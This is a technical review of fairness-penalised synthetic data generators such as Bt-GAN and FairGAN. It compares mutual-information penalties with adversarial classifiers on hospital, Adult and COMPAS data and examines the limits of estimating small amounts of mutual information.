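The experiments compared Bt-GAN with HealthGAN, which has no fairness term, and FairGAN, which uses adversarial training. Models trained on each synthetic dataset predicted death and length of stay. Regression models trained on Bt-GAN's data were 0.5 to 3.1 points less accurate than those trained on real data. The gap was 0.8 to 2.0 points for HealthGAN and 2.6 to 4.7 for FairGAN.

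The parity gaps between White and Black patients, in percentage points and ignoring direction, were:

| Prediction | Real data | HealthGAN | FairGAN | Bt-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 4.6 | 15.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Death in intensive care | 3.1 | 33.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Stay over 3 days | 2.2 | 22.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Stay over 7 days | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

HealthGAN exaggerated three of the four gaps, which matches what Nam and colleagues found with images. Bt-GAN's lead over FairGAN is less clear. On the two mortality tasks, FairGAN's gaps are about half a point with a standard deviation of more than a point, so they are also consistent with zero. The last row is weak evidence about any method, because even the model trained on real data almost never identified a long stay correctly (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 7%).

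Ramachandranpillai and colleagues also compared AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. The largest difference in AUROC between White and Black patients was 0.150 for HealthGAN, 0.061 for FairGAN and 0.013 for Bt-GAN.

Some of Bt-GAN's figures are suspiciously exact. For death in intensive care, the parity gap is 0.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000. The held-out data contain 6,328 intensive care stays, of which roughly 500 would belong to Black patients. Changing the prediction for one of those stays would move the rate for Black patients by 0.2 percentage points, so a gap that stays below 0.05 points from run to run would be very unlikely. The gaps may instead have been measured on synthetic patients, which can be generated in any number.

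### Separating the penalty from the sampling

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues also tested a variant, Bt-GAN-minus, which has the fairness penalty but not the subgroup sampling. Alpha-precision measures how realistic the synthetic records are, and beta-recall measures how much of the variety in the real data they cover. The discriminative score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. Leakage is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts ethnicity from the outcome labels (data leakage) or from a downstream model's predictions (model leakage).

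| Measure | HealthGAN | FairGAN | Bt-GAN-minus | Bt-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-precision (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Beta-recall (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Discriminative score (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Data leakage | 63.2% | 60.8% | 50.5% | 49.9% |
| Model leakage | 65.4% | 63.0% | 49.2% | 48.3% |

Adding the sampling barely changed the leakage, so the reduction in leakage doesn't depend on it. The sampling did raise alpha-precision from 0.70 to 0.81, almost to HealthGAN's level. It also corrected the subgroup shares. Both HealthGAN and Bt-GAN-minus generated too few patients who were 45 or younger and too few who died.

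The drop from 0.82 to 0.70 can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because HealthGAN has a different architecture and loss. A fair comparison would be with Bt-GAN-minus at α = 0, which the fidelity results don't include. The score of 0.70 also has a standard deviation of 0.15, which is larger than the drop.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Bt-GAN was also tested on two standard fairness datasets. Adult contains US census records from 1994, with sex as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as the outcome. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, with ethnicity as the protected attribute and a high risk score as the outcome. Few labels are missing from either dataset, so Bt-GAN used the ordinary GAN loss instead of Triple-GAN's. The comparison included DECAF, a GAN that removes chosen causal links.

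| Dataset and method | Precision | Recall | AUROC gap | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, real data | 0.902 | 0.921 | 0.198 | 12.1 |
| Adult, FairGAN | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.089 | 9.7 |
| Adult, DECAF | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| Adult, Bt-GAN | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| COMPAS, real data | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.239 | 25.8 |
| COMPAS, FairGAN | 0.785 | 0.832 | 0.045 | 20.5 |
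| COMPAS, DECAF | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.021 | 0.3 |
| COMPAS, Bt-GAN | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

On these figures, Bt-GAN removes a 26-point gap from COMPAS, while precision falls by less than one point and recall falls by 1.5 points.

DECAF's results in the table above differ greatly from those in *FairX* (Sikder, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that shares three of Bt-GAN's four authors. In *FairX*, a model trained on DECAF's version of Adult gave the favourable prediction to one sex only 52% as often as to the other. On COMPAS, a model trained on DECAF's data was 45% accurate, against 66% with the original data. The two papers may have used different DECAF settings or different versions of the datasets, but a reader can't rely on the table's ranking without knowing why the results differ.

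### Which attribute value belongs with a generated record

The penalty can only work if generated records and attribute values form meaningful pairs. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues describe S as "a constant vector-encoded representation of sensitive features", but a constant has zero mutual information with everything. What the penalty can do depends on where S comes from:

| Source of S | True I(W;S) | What the penalty can change |
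|---|---|---|
| One fixed value for every record | Always zero | Nothing |
| A random real patient | Always zero | Nothing |
| An input to the generator, alongside the label | Can be above zero | The features, but not the link between label and S |
| A column that the generator produces | Can be above zero | The links between S and both features and label |

The first two options are unlikely. The paper's task definition includes S in the synthetic dataset, and one of its experiments measures correlations with ethnicity there, so each generated record must have its own ethnicity. "Constant" probably means the penalty doesn't alter S. Ragonesi and colleagues similarly describe the distribution of their attribute as static because only the features change during training.

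That reading suggests that S is an input. In Triple-GAN the label is also an input, so the link between label and ethnicity depends on how the program draws them. If it draws them together from real patients, the original link remains and the penalty can't change it. If it draws them independently, the labels satisfy statistical parity even without the penalty. Neither case applies to Adult and COMPAS if the generator produces every column there.

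### A convergence theorem that conflicts with the penalty

A theorem in *Bt-GAN* states that the generator and classifier reach their best loss only when both match the real data distribution. But such a generator would keep the bias in the original data, so the mutual information I(W;S) would stay above zero.

The proof relies on a theorem by Li and colleagues and on the fact that Bt-GAN leaves Triple-GAN's discriminator unchanged. But the penalty changes the generator's loss. Li and colleagues allow extra terms only if each measures the divergence between two of the distributions that the game is meant to make equal. Such terms vanish once the distributions match, but I(W;S) does not.

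If the real data are biased, matching them never minimises the combined loss. Suppose the generator matches the real data and then moves a small distance towards independence. The penalty falls at least in proportion to the size of the move, while the GAN loss rises only with its square, so a small enough move lowers the combined loss. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues end their proof by saying that training finds "a balance between accuracy and fairness". That statement is correct, but it contradicts the theorem.

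The balance can be calculated for the earlier example of two equal groups with favourable-outcome rates of 30% and 11%. With the ordinary GAN loss, perfectly trained networks, and a discriminator that sees both group and outcome, the total loss at α = 0.5 is lowest when the rates are about 25% and 15%. The parity gap shrinks from 19 points to about 10, and even α = 1 leaves a gap of about 6 points. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and a weak discriminator would let the penalty narrow the gap further. Still, the loss alone doesn't explain why Bt-GAN's gaps are almost exactly zero at α = 0.5.

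The final filter creates a similar problem. If the discriminator estimated the ratio p_data/p_g perfectly, the surviving records would follow the distribution p_g × p_data/p_g, which is p_data, so the filter would restore all of the original bias. In practice, the discriminator comes from pretraining and estimates the ratio for the generator at that stage. If pretraining went well, that ratio is close to 1 everywhere and the filter barely changes the distribution of the records.

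### The proxy that survived

To test whether the penalty handles proxies, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues added an artificial column to the hospital data that equalled 1 for 95% of Black patients and 0 for 95% of White patients. In the synthetic data, the column was as strongly correlated with ethnicity as before, but both were much less correlated with mortality. They conclude that the penalty accounts for proxies.

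I(W;S) therefore stayed far from zero. Given the cohort's proportions of Black and White patients, the column alone carries about 0.21 nats of information about which group a patient belongs to, out of a possible 0.33. The whole record must carry at least 0.21 nats, more than 150 times the limit calculated earlier for ruling out 5-point parity gaps between two equal groups.

The link between ethnicity and the outcome weakened. This could still be useful, since a model trained on such data gains less from using the proxy to predict mortality. But it is a much narrower result than independence between S and the whole record. The same pattern would also appear if the program drew labels and ethnicities independently, with or without a penalty.

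### What a leakage of 50% means

The leakage score that guessing would produce depends on the mix of patients. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) introduced the two leakage measures that *Bt-GAN* uses. They trained and tested their classifiers on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing scored 50%. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues don't state whether they balanced their groups. In the full cohort, guessing "White" every time would be right 71% of the time, and among only Black and White patients, about 90%. Every leakage figure they report is below 66%, which makes sense only if the classifier saw two groups of equal size. If so, a leakage of about 50% means that the labels reveal nothing.

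The figures for the other methods are harder to explain. With two balanced groups and a single yes-or-no prediction, the best possible accuracy in guessing the group from the prediction is 50% plus half the parity gap. HealthGAN's 33.1-point gap for death in intensive care implies a model leakage of 66.6%, close to the reported 65.4%. FairGAN's 0.5-point gap implies 50.3%, but the reported figure is 63.0%. The gap for the model trained on real data implies 51.6%, but the reported figure is 60%. Wang and colleagues used a model's raw scores, which can reveal more than its yes-or-no predictions. If Ramachandranpillai and colleagues did the same, that could explain the differences.

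These tests also never show the classifier the features. In the proxy experiment, someone who looked only at the artificial column could identify a patient's group 95% of the time if the two groups were balanced, even if the labels contained no information about the group. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in real photographs, which they had balanced so that each activity label appeared equally often with men and women. The labels predicted gender only 54.0% of the time, but the outputs of a model trained on the photographs predicted it 74.8% of the time.

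### Code, replications and successors

In *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 methods for generating health records and listed Bt-GAN as not open source. They therefore left it out of their benchmark, which covered seven methods with public code. FairX doesn't include Bt-GAN either, although Sikder and colleagues plan to add it. Without the code, outsiders can't check how Bt-GAN pairs records with ethnicities or what its sampling formula does.

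Bt-GAN's developers have since tried another approach. Sikder, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Fair Syntax-agnostic Data by Learning and Distilling Fair Representation*, warn that adding fairness objectives to a generator's training can make it unstable. Their newer model first learns a compressed representation of the data, using a penalty on distance covariance (another measure of dependence), then generates records from that representation. Their review of related work doesn't mention Bt-GAN.

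Other groups have also moved away from MINE and GANs. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) penalises a kernel-based measure of dependence in a generator that also protects privacy. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates records by gradually removing noise, and draws the protected attribute uniformly when sampling. Making group sizes equal doesn't by itself make outcome rates equal, so this doesn't guarantee demographic parity, although the paper treats it as parity by construction.

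DECAF's approach has had much more testing than Bt-GAN's. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) applied it to ten generators in 2,640 runs on Adult and COMPAS. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Bt-GAN.

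## The case that an adversarial classifier does the same job

Six years before Bt-GAN, *FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a generator of fair tabular data that doesn't estimate mutual information. A second discriminator predicts the protected attribute S from each generated record, and the generator is trained to make those predictions fail. For a yes-or-no attribute, this penalty and the MINE penalty measure almost the same quantity and train in almost the same way, although advocates of MINE present theirs as an alternative to this kind of adversarial training.

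### FairGAN's two discriminators

FairGAN draws S at its real proportions and passes it to the generator along with the noise. The generator then produces X and Y, so every record has its own attribute value. The first discriminator, D1, sees X, Y and S and judges whether the record is real. The second, D2, sees only X and Y and estimates the probability that S = 1. The loss is:

min over G, max over D1 and D2: V1 + λ · V2

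V1 = E_real[log D1(x,y,s)] + E_generated[log(1 − D1(x,y,s))]

V2 = E_generated, S=1[log D2(x,y)] + E_generated, S=0[log(1 − D2(x,y))]

V1 is the ordinary GAN loss, and λ is the penalty weight. To produce categorical columns, FairGAN borrows an autoencoder from medGAN, an earlier GAN for patient records. An autoencoder compresses records and reconstructs them, and its decoder turns the generator's output into a finished record. Training has three stages:

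1. The autoencoder trains on real records for 200 epochs.
2. The generator and D1 train for 2,000 epochs without the fairness term.
3. The generator, D1 and D2 train together for another 2,000 epochs.

Each round of the third stage starts with one update of D1 and one of the generator on the GAN loss. The generator then produces two batches of equal size, one for each value of S, and D2 and the generator each take one step on these batches. The decoder also keeps training, because its initial weights were learned from biased records.

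Xu and colleagues prove that, with optimal discriminators, the generator's loss is a constant plus:

2 · JSD(real, generated) + 2λ · JSD(generated with S = 1, generated with S = 0)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first term is zero only if the generated data match the real data, including the real differences between groups. The second is zero only if those differences are gone. Unless the real data are already independent of S, no generator can make both terms zero, so the best it can do is a compromise. (The published constant, −(2 + λ) log 4, should be −(1 + λ) log 4, but this doesn't affect where the minimum lies.)

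For two groups of equal size with favourable-outcome rates of 30% and 11%, the formula at λ = 1 gives compromise rates of about 22% and 18%, which narrows the gap from 19 points to about 4.

*Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach, using images. Its generator produces an image X together with an outcome Y, such as whether annotators would call a face attractive. A fairness classifier predicts the protected attribute S from the outcome alone, while another term rewards the generator when S is recognisable in the image. The method therefore aims to reduce I(Y;S) and deliberately keeps I(X;S) high. Because the fairness classifier trains only on real outcomes, it continues to rely on the original bias, and the generator could lower the fairness term more by reversing that bias than by removing it. The realism terms limit this. FairGAN avoids the problem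 by retraining D2 on generated records.

*FairFinGAN* (2026), a paper on synthetic financial data, describes the methods that followed. FairGAN+ trains a classifier alongside the generator, and TabFairGAN adds a fairness penalty to a Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different loss to make outputs realistic.

### Results on Adult

Xu and colleagues tested FairGAN on the Adult census records, with sex as the protected attribute S and λ = 1. They compared it with an ordinary GAN and two simple baselines. NaïveFairGAN-I trains an ordinary GAN without the S column and then assigns S at random. NaïveFairGAN-II has two discriminators, like FairGAN, but its first discriminator doesn't see S. Its generator does best by producing the same blend of the two groups' real distributions for both groups.

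They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, to predict income without using S, and tested it on real records.

| Training data | Parity gap in the data (points) | Parity gap in predictions for real people (points) | Accuracy on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.9 | 17.8 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 18.0 | 17.1 | 83.6% |
| NaïveFairGAN-I | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4% |
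| NaïveFairGAN-II | 0.6 | 15.8 | 83.6% |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2% |

FairGAN removed about three-quarters of the gap in predictions and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the ordinary GAN. Its results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points for the gap in the data and 4.2 for the gap in predictions. The 4.1-point gap in the data is close to what the theorem predicts for the 30% and 11% example, though this is partly coincidence, since Adult's two groups differ in size and its records have many other columns.

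The baselines' data has almost no parity gap, yet it barely helps real people, whose features still contain proxies for sex. These datasets would score nearly perfectly under either an adversary or a MINE penalty, because sex (S) is independent of the rest of the record in them.

Bt-GAN may share NaïveFairGAN-II's design. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues define x as the non-sensitive features and write their discriminator as D(x,y), so as written it doesn't receive S. A generator could then fool the discriminator and minimize the penalty by copying the real features and labels and making S independent of them. But the proxy column in their experiment remained associated with ethnicity, so either the discriminator did receive S or training stopped far from that solution.

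Xu and colleagues checked FairGAN's data for proxies by training another linear SVM to predict S from the features. Its balanced error, the average of the two groups' error rates, was 0.154 on the real data and 0.386 on FairGAN's data. Random guessing would give 0.5.

An error of 0.386 is still well below the error rate of guessing. By the data-processing inequality, it implies that the features contain at least 0.026 nats about S when the groups are equal in size, which is about 20 times the limit for ruling out a 5-point parity gap. The true amount could be much higher, because a linear classifier misses non-linear proxies. Xu and colleagues' definition of a fair dataset requires a high error from every possible classifier, but they tested only one. Their downstream results give some reason for concern. A decision tree trained on FairGAN's data had a 7.5-point gap on real people, compared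 with 4.6 points for the linear SVM, although the tree's standard deviation was 6.4 points.

As λ increased from 0 to 2, the parity gaps fell substantially, both in the data and in the SVM's predictions for real people. The distance between the real and generated distributions rose slightly, and accuracy fell slightly.

### The same distance between groups

Each joint probability p(w,s) equals p(s) · p(w|s). Substituting this into the definition of mutual information cancels p(s) inside the logarithm and leaves:

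I(W;S) = Σ p(s) · KL( p(w|s) ‖ p(w) )

The sum runs over the values of S, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If S has two values and a share π of the records has S = 1, this becomes:

I(W;S) = π · KL(p₁ ‖ m) + (1 − π) · KL(p₀ ‖ m), where m = π · p₁ + (1 − π) · p₀

Here p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' distributions of generated records. The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, weighted by group size. FairGAN's theorem contains the same divergence with equal weights. With two groups of equal size, an optimal D2 therefore measures the same quantity as an optimal statistics network, apart from a constant and a factor of 2.

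In the 30% and 11% example, the best possible D2 gives a record with a favourable outcome a 73.2% chance of belonging to group A. Dividing this by 50%, the chance without knowing the outcome, and taking the logarithm gives 0.381, the optimal MINE score for that combination of outcome and group. The same conversion works for every record: T(w,s) = log [ p(s|w) / p(s) ].

For groups of equal size, the factor of 2 makes FairGAN's λ = 1 as strong as a MINE penalty with α = 2, which is four times the α = 0.5 in Bt-GAN.

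### What group size changes

Mutual information gives a small group little weight. In the table, the rates stay at 30% and 11%, and only the size of the disadvantaged group changes.

| Disadvantaged group's share of the data | I(W;S) in nats | Equal-weight divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.029 |

The parity gap is 19 points in every row. At a 1% share, the mutual information is below 0.00125 nats, the threshold that would rule out a 5-point gap between equally sized groups. A threshold set for equally sized groups could therefore miss a severe disparity affecting a small group. The 10% row is close to Bt-GAN's hospital data, where Black patients make up about a tenth of the Black and White patients combined.

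A smaller penalty doesn't necessarily leave a larger gap, because the GAN loss also gives small groups less weight. With ideal training and α = 2, the trade-off between the two losses leaves a gap of about 4 points whether the disadvantaged group's share is 50% or 10%. FairGAN's equal batches keep the penalty at full strength, while the GAN loss still gives the smaller group less weight. At λ = 1 and a 10% share, this reduces the gap to about 2 points, mostly by moving the small group's outcome rate towards the large group's.

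In real training, a weaker signal is also harder to distinguish from sampling noise, and a batch of 100 records would contain only about ten from the small group. Equal batches solve this too, but they don't require an adversary. If S is an input to the generator, a MINE penalty can also use them, and it then estimates the equal-weight divergence.

### Whether a MINE penalty is adversarial

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues repeat the claim by Ragonesi and colleagues that the estimator doesn't compete with the network it penalises. Yet the training problem that Ragonesi and colleagues write down is:

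min over the main network: task loss + λ · (max over T: the MINE estimate)

The main network minimises the same quantity that T maximises, so training is a minimax game like FairGAN's. Bt-GAN's loss has the same structure, with the generator in place of the main network. *Scalable Infomin Learning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives a single minimax formula that covers both networks that predict the attribute and networks that distinguish intact pairs from shuffled ones.

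Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) had already derived adversarial training from mutual information in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*. Their adversary outputs q(s|w), its estimated probability of s given w. It is trained to maximize the average of log q(s|w) − log p(s), while the encoder is trained to minimize it. If q is exactly right, this average equals the mutual information. Otherwise it falls short by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and q. MINE's estimate similarly falls short when T isn't optimal. In both cases the size of the shortfall is unknown, since calculating it would require the true probabilities.

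Gupta and colleagues object that the adversary's capacity often limits adversarial methods. The same objection applies to a statistics network, especially one as small as Bt-GAN's.

The methods also overlap in practice. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) describes a dependence measure whose formula is the standard GAN discriminator loss, with intact pairs as the real examples and shuffled pairs as the fakes. *FairEnc* (2026), which introduces a glaucoma detection model, notes that an information estimator called CLUB can also use discriminators trained for adversarial debiasing.

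Ragonesi and colleagues argued on practical grounds that an adversary's gradients vanish if it becomes too accurate. This does happen when two distributions barely overlap. If D2 can distinguish the groups with near certainty, a small change to a record doesn't alter its output, so the generator learns nothing from D2.

For a yes-or-no attribute, a fully trained MINE network has the same weakness. When the groups don't overlap, mutual information is at its maximum, 0.693 nats for equal groups. The optimal score is then log 2 for every intact pair, and small changes to a record don't change it. Mutual information with a binary attribute is bounded, although Ragonesi and colleagues rely partly on its being unbounded. More generally, when both networks are optimal and the groups and penalty weights match, the two penalties are equal for every generator, so their gradients are too.

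Vanishing gradients are also less of a problem for D2 than for the discriminator that separates real records from fake ones. The goal is for the two groups to overlap completely, and at that point D2 outputs 0.5, where it is most sensitive to changes in the record. FairGAN's design also allows D2 to take 80 steps for each generator step, as MINE did in one of Ragonesi and colleagues' experiments.

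### Differences that remain

The losses behave differently when the networks are imperfect. FairGAN's V2 is an average over records, so its minibatch gradients are correct on average for a given D2. MINE's minibatch gradients are biased because its loss takes the logarithm of a batch average.

MINE's extra freedom doesn't make its bound tighter either. Any statistics network can be turned into an adversary:

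q(s|w) = p(s) · exp T(w,s) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the average of exp T over the attribute values, weighted by how common they are, and it makes the probabilities for each record add up to 1. The two lower bounds on mutual information are then:

MINE: E_joint[T] − log E[Z(w)]

Adversary: E_joint[T] − E[log Z(w)]

The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the adversary's bound is always at least as high as MINE's. In the 30% and 11% example, doubling the optimal scores reduced the MINE estimate from 0.029 to 0.003 nats, while an adversary built from the same doubled scores gives 0.006 nats.

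MINE has a clearer advantage when the attribute is continuous, such as age in years. An adversary that predicts age by minimising squared error can only learn the average age for each kind of record. Suppose the records reveal how far someone is from the average age but not in which direction. The best prediction is then the same for everyone, and the adversary detects nothing. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this kind. It uses two networks to transform the representation and the attribute so that they are as correlated as possible. The paper describes this as an adversarial algorithm, although it estimates a general measure of dependence, as MINE does. A squared-error adversary doesn't have this problem when the attribute S is yes-or-no, because the average of S is then the probability that S = 1.

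### Comparisons between the two

"Scalable Infomin Learning" comes closest to a controlled comparison, though it concerns learned representations instead of generated records. Chen and colleagues tested a correlation-based adversary like Grari and colleagues' and a network that classifies pairs as intact or shuffled, which they describe as a variant of MINE. They gave each at least as much training time as their own, faster method, and tuned the penalty weights to keep the representations about equally useful. They measured the remaining dependence on the attribute on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (one determines the other).

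| Data and attribute | No penalty | Adversary | MINE variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census tracts, share of women | 0.92 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| Adult, race | 0.94 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.13 |
| Drawn shapes, type of shape | 0.91 | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| Photographs of faces, expression | 0.76 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |

Neither the adversary nor the MINE variant is consistently better. The adversary did better on Adult, the dataset most like the ones a fair GAN would use, but the measure of dependence is the quantity the adversary trains on, which could favour it. A more neutral test on the two image datasets used a classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. For shapes, the classifier was right 55% of the time after the adversary and 54% after the MINE variant. For faces, it was right 73% and 76% of the time. Guessing would score 33% for shapes and 50%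 for faces, so both methods left a good deal of information about the attribute in the representation.

Training time may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues suggest that the MINE variant did poorly on the fairness datasets because it needed longer to train. In a separate test of how well each network detects dependence, it was the most powerful method, but it trained for 30 seconds, while the adversary trained for 14.

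*A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) reports a larger difference between text classifiers. The classifier trained with an adversarial loss broke down once the penalty weight exceeded 5, while the one trained with estimates of mutual information stayed stable and often hid the attribute better. Those estimates didn't come from MINE, so we can't tell from this result whether MINE would be as stable.

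The published comparisons that involve MINE change several things at once. Ragonesi and colleagues took their adversarial baselines from earlier papers without rerunning them. Bt-GAN outperformed FairGAN on most measures, but the two differ in architecture, sampling and penalty strength. In Bt-GAN's experiments, FairGAN also removed only a fifth of Adult's parity gap, far less than Xu and colleagues report. A fair test would train the same GAN twice with the same batches, the same number of inner steps and matched penalty weights, changing only the network that measures dependence, but nobody appears to have published one.

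## The case for replacing the neural lower bound

MINE estimates a lower bound on mutual information. This suits maximisation, because raising the bound guarantees that the true value is at least as high. A fairness penalty lowers the bound instead, which can leave the true value unchanged. For this reason, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, argue that lower bounds are unsuitable for minimisation. Gupta and colleagues make the same objection to adversaries, and add that most methods train the adversary for only one or a few steps per round, which widens the gap between the bound and the true value.

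Two yes-or-no columns of a generated table can reveal S together even if neither reveals it alone, as when S is their exclusive-or. If the groups are equal in size, the mutual information between the two columns and S is 0.693 nats, but a statistics network that scores each column separately and adds the scores can never estimate more than zero. A generator trained against that network could satisfy the penalty by moving information about S out of single columns and into their combination. A larger network would detect this pattern but could miss a more complicated one.

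Gupta and colleagues found something similar in practice. They examined representations from adversarial methods whose developers had shown that a newly trained classifier could not recover S. After standard scaling, which subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary recovered S easily. Scaling is reversible, so it adds no information, and the representations must already have contained S. Some predictors trained on these representations had larger parity gaps than a predictor trained with no fairness constraint. These methods used adversaries instead of MINE, but MINE also relies on a network to find the dependence.

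### Limits on measuring large amounts of information

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number no higher than the true mutual information 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, that number is at most 2 log N + 5 with a probability of at least 96%.

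Their informal argument traces the difficulty to one term of the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which subtracts the logarithm of an average of exp T over shuffled pairs. A few very rare pairs with high scores can dominate that average, and an event with probability 1/N fails to appear in N samples at least a quarter of the time. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and F. In the best case, every intact pair in the sample scores F and every shuffled pair in the sample scores 0. But a fraction 1/N of all shuffled pairs could also score F without appearing in the sample. Those pairs would raise the true average of exp T to at least exp(F)/N, so the estimate can't safely exceed F − log(exp(F)/N) = log N.

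McAllester and Stratos also found an error in MINE's sample-size theorem. The proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality to exp T, whose range grows exponentially with M, the limit on the scores. The required number of samples therefore grows exponentially with M.

These results matter little for a yes-or-no protected attribute, because I(W;S) cannot exceed the entropy of S, which is at most 0.693 nats. With 100 samples, the limit of 2 log N + 5 is 14.2 nats, about twenty times that maximum. If the two groups are equal in size, rare pairs with huge scores don't arise either, because the optimal score never exceeds log 2. They can arise when one group is very small. If a group makes up 1% of the data, the optimal score for its members can reach 4.6.

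Song and Ermon's variance results also mostly concern large values of mutual information. Even with a perfect statistics network, the variance of a MINE-f estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least (exp(I) − 1)/n, and the same holds for MINE when n is large. With 100 pairs and a true value of 10 nats, the standard deviation is at least 15 nats. This minimum falls to 0.1 nats when the true value is 0.693 nats, and to 0.017 nats when it is 0.029 nats.

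Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise after the data are processed, and should double when the data contain two independent copies of the same pair. No estimator passed every test on images. Estimators that model the distributions themselves did badly when the true mutual information was low, while estimators that learn a density ratio, such as MINE, did badly when it was high. A fairness penalty operates where mutual information is low, and there the density-ratio estimators did better.

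### How small the information has to be

The more serious difficulty is precision near zero. Let d be the largest parity gap that any decision rule could produce from the records. It equals half the summed absolute difference between the two groups' distributions, a quantity known as the total variation distance. If the groups are equal in size, each group's distribution lies at a distance of d/2 from their average. By Pinsker's inequality, a Kullback–Leibler divergence is at least twice the square of this distance, so each group's divergence from the average is at least d²/2. Mutual information is the mean of those two divergences, which gives:

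parity gap ≤ √(2 · I(W;S))

This is a tighter version of Gupta and colleagues' theorem. For a group that makes up a share π of the data, the same steps limit the gap to √(I / (2π(1 − π))). The table shows how low the mutual information has to be, in nats, to guarantee that no decision rule exceeds a given gap.

| Largest gap allowed | Two equal groups | Minority of 10% | Minority of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
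| 10 points | 0.005 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 |
| 5 points | 0.00125 | 0.00045 | 0.00005 |
| 1 point | 0.00005 | 0.000018 | 0.000002 |

A better proof wouldn't relax these thresholds much. Favourable-outcome rates of 50.5% and 49.5% in two equal groups really do correspond to 0.00005 nats.

Sampling noise alone makes such values hard to measure. With a perfect statistics network and independently drawn pairs, the standard deviation of a small estimate is about 2√(I/n). If the true value is 0.00005 nats, the noise is as large as the value at 80,000 pairs and a tenth as large at 8 million. A generator can supply that many, but the network also has to learn its scores precisely. By a standard approximation, a simple classifier with k fitted weights and n training records falls short of the best achievable bound by about k/(2n) nats on new records. With 1,000 weights, reducing that shortfall to 0.00005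 nats takes 10 million records.

Someone who needs parity only in the outcome column can instead generate a million records and count the outcomes in each group, which measures the gap to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The extra precision is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every column and every decision rule.

### What recent tests measured

Recent benchmarks don't show whether any estimator is precise enough. Foresti and colleagues round their errors, so MINE's reported error of 0.00 on independent images could be as large as 0.005 nats, enough to allow a gap of 10 percentage points. The smallest nonzero true mutual information in their image tests was 0.5 nats, which is 72% of the maximum for a yes-or-no attribute.

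An error of 0.00 on independent data is also weak evidence that an estimator works. On compressed photographs, a nearest-neighbour estimator called WKL had an error of 0.00 when the true value was zero, but its error was 0.50 at 0.5 nats, 1.00 at 1 nat and so on up to 2.3. An estimator that always returned zero would have the same errors. MINDE-C, an estimator based on diffusion models, had the opposite problem and was off by 0.07 nats on independent photographs. A developer who took an estimate of 0.07 nats at face value could not rule out a gap of 37 points, even though the data have none.

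*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested estimators on Gaussian data, handwritten digits and film reviews, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. The lowest value, 2 bits (1.39 nats), is twice the maximum for a yes-or-no attribute. Neither benchmark tested whether an estimator can distinguish 0.00005 nats from 0.001.

### Training a fresh classifier

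In the usual check, which doesn't require estimating mutual information, the developer freezes the generator, produces new records, and trains a classifier from scratch to predict S from them. The classifier should be stronger than the network used in training, and the developer should score it on unseen records, with equal numbers from each group.

A classifier that scores well proves that the outputs allow a parity gap, because its guess can itself be used as a decision rule. If it identifies the group correctly 55% of the time, treating a guess of "group A" as the favourable outcome produces a parity gap of 10 points. If the gap is limited to one point, no classifier can score above 50.5%. With 40,000 test records, a score of 50.5% is two standard deviations above guessing.

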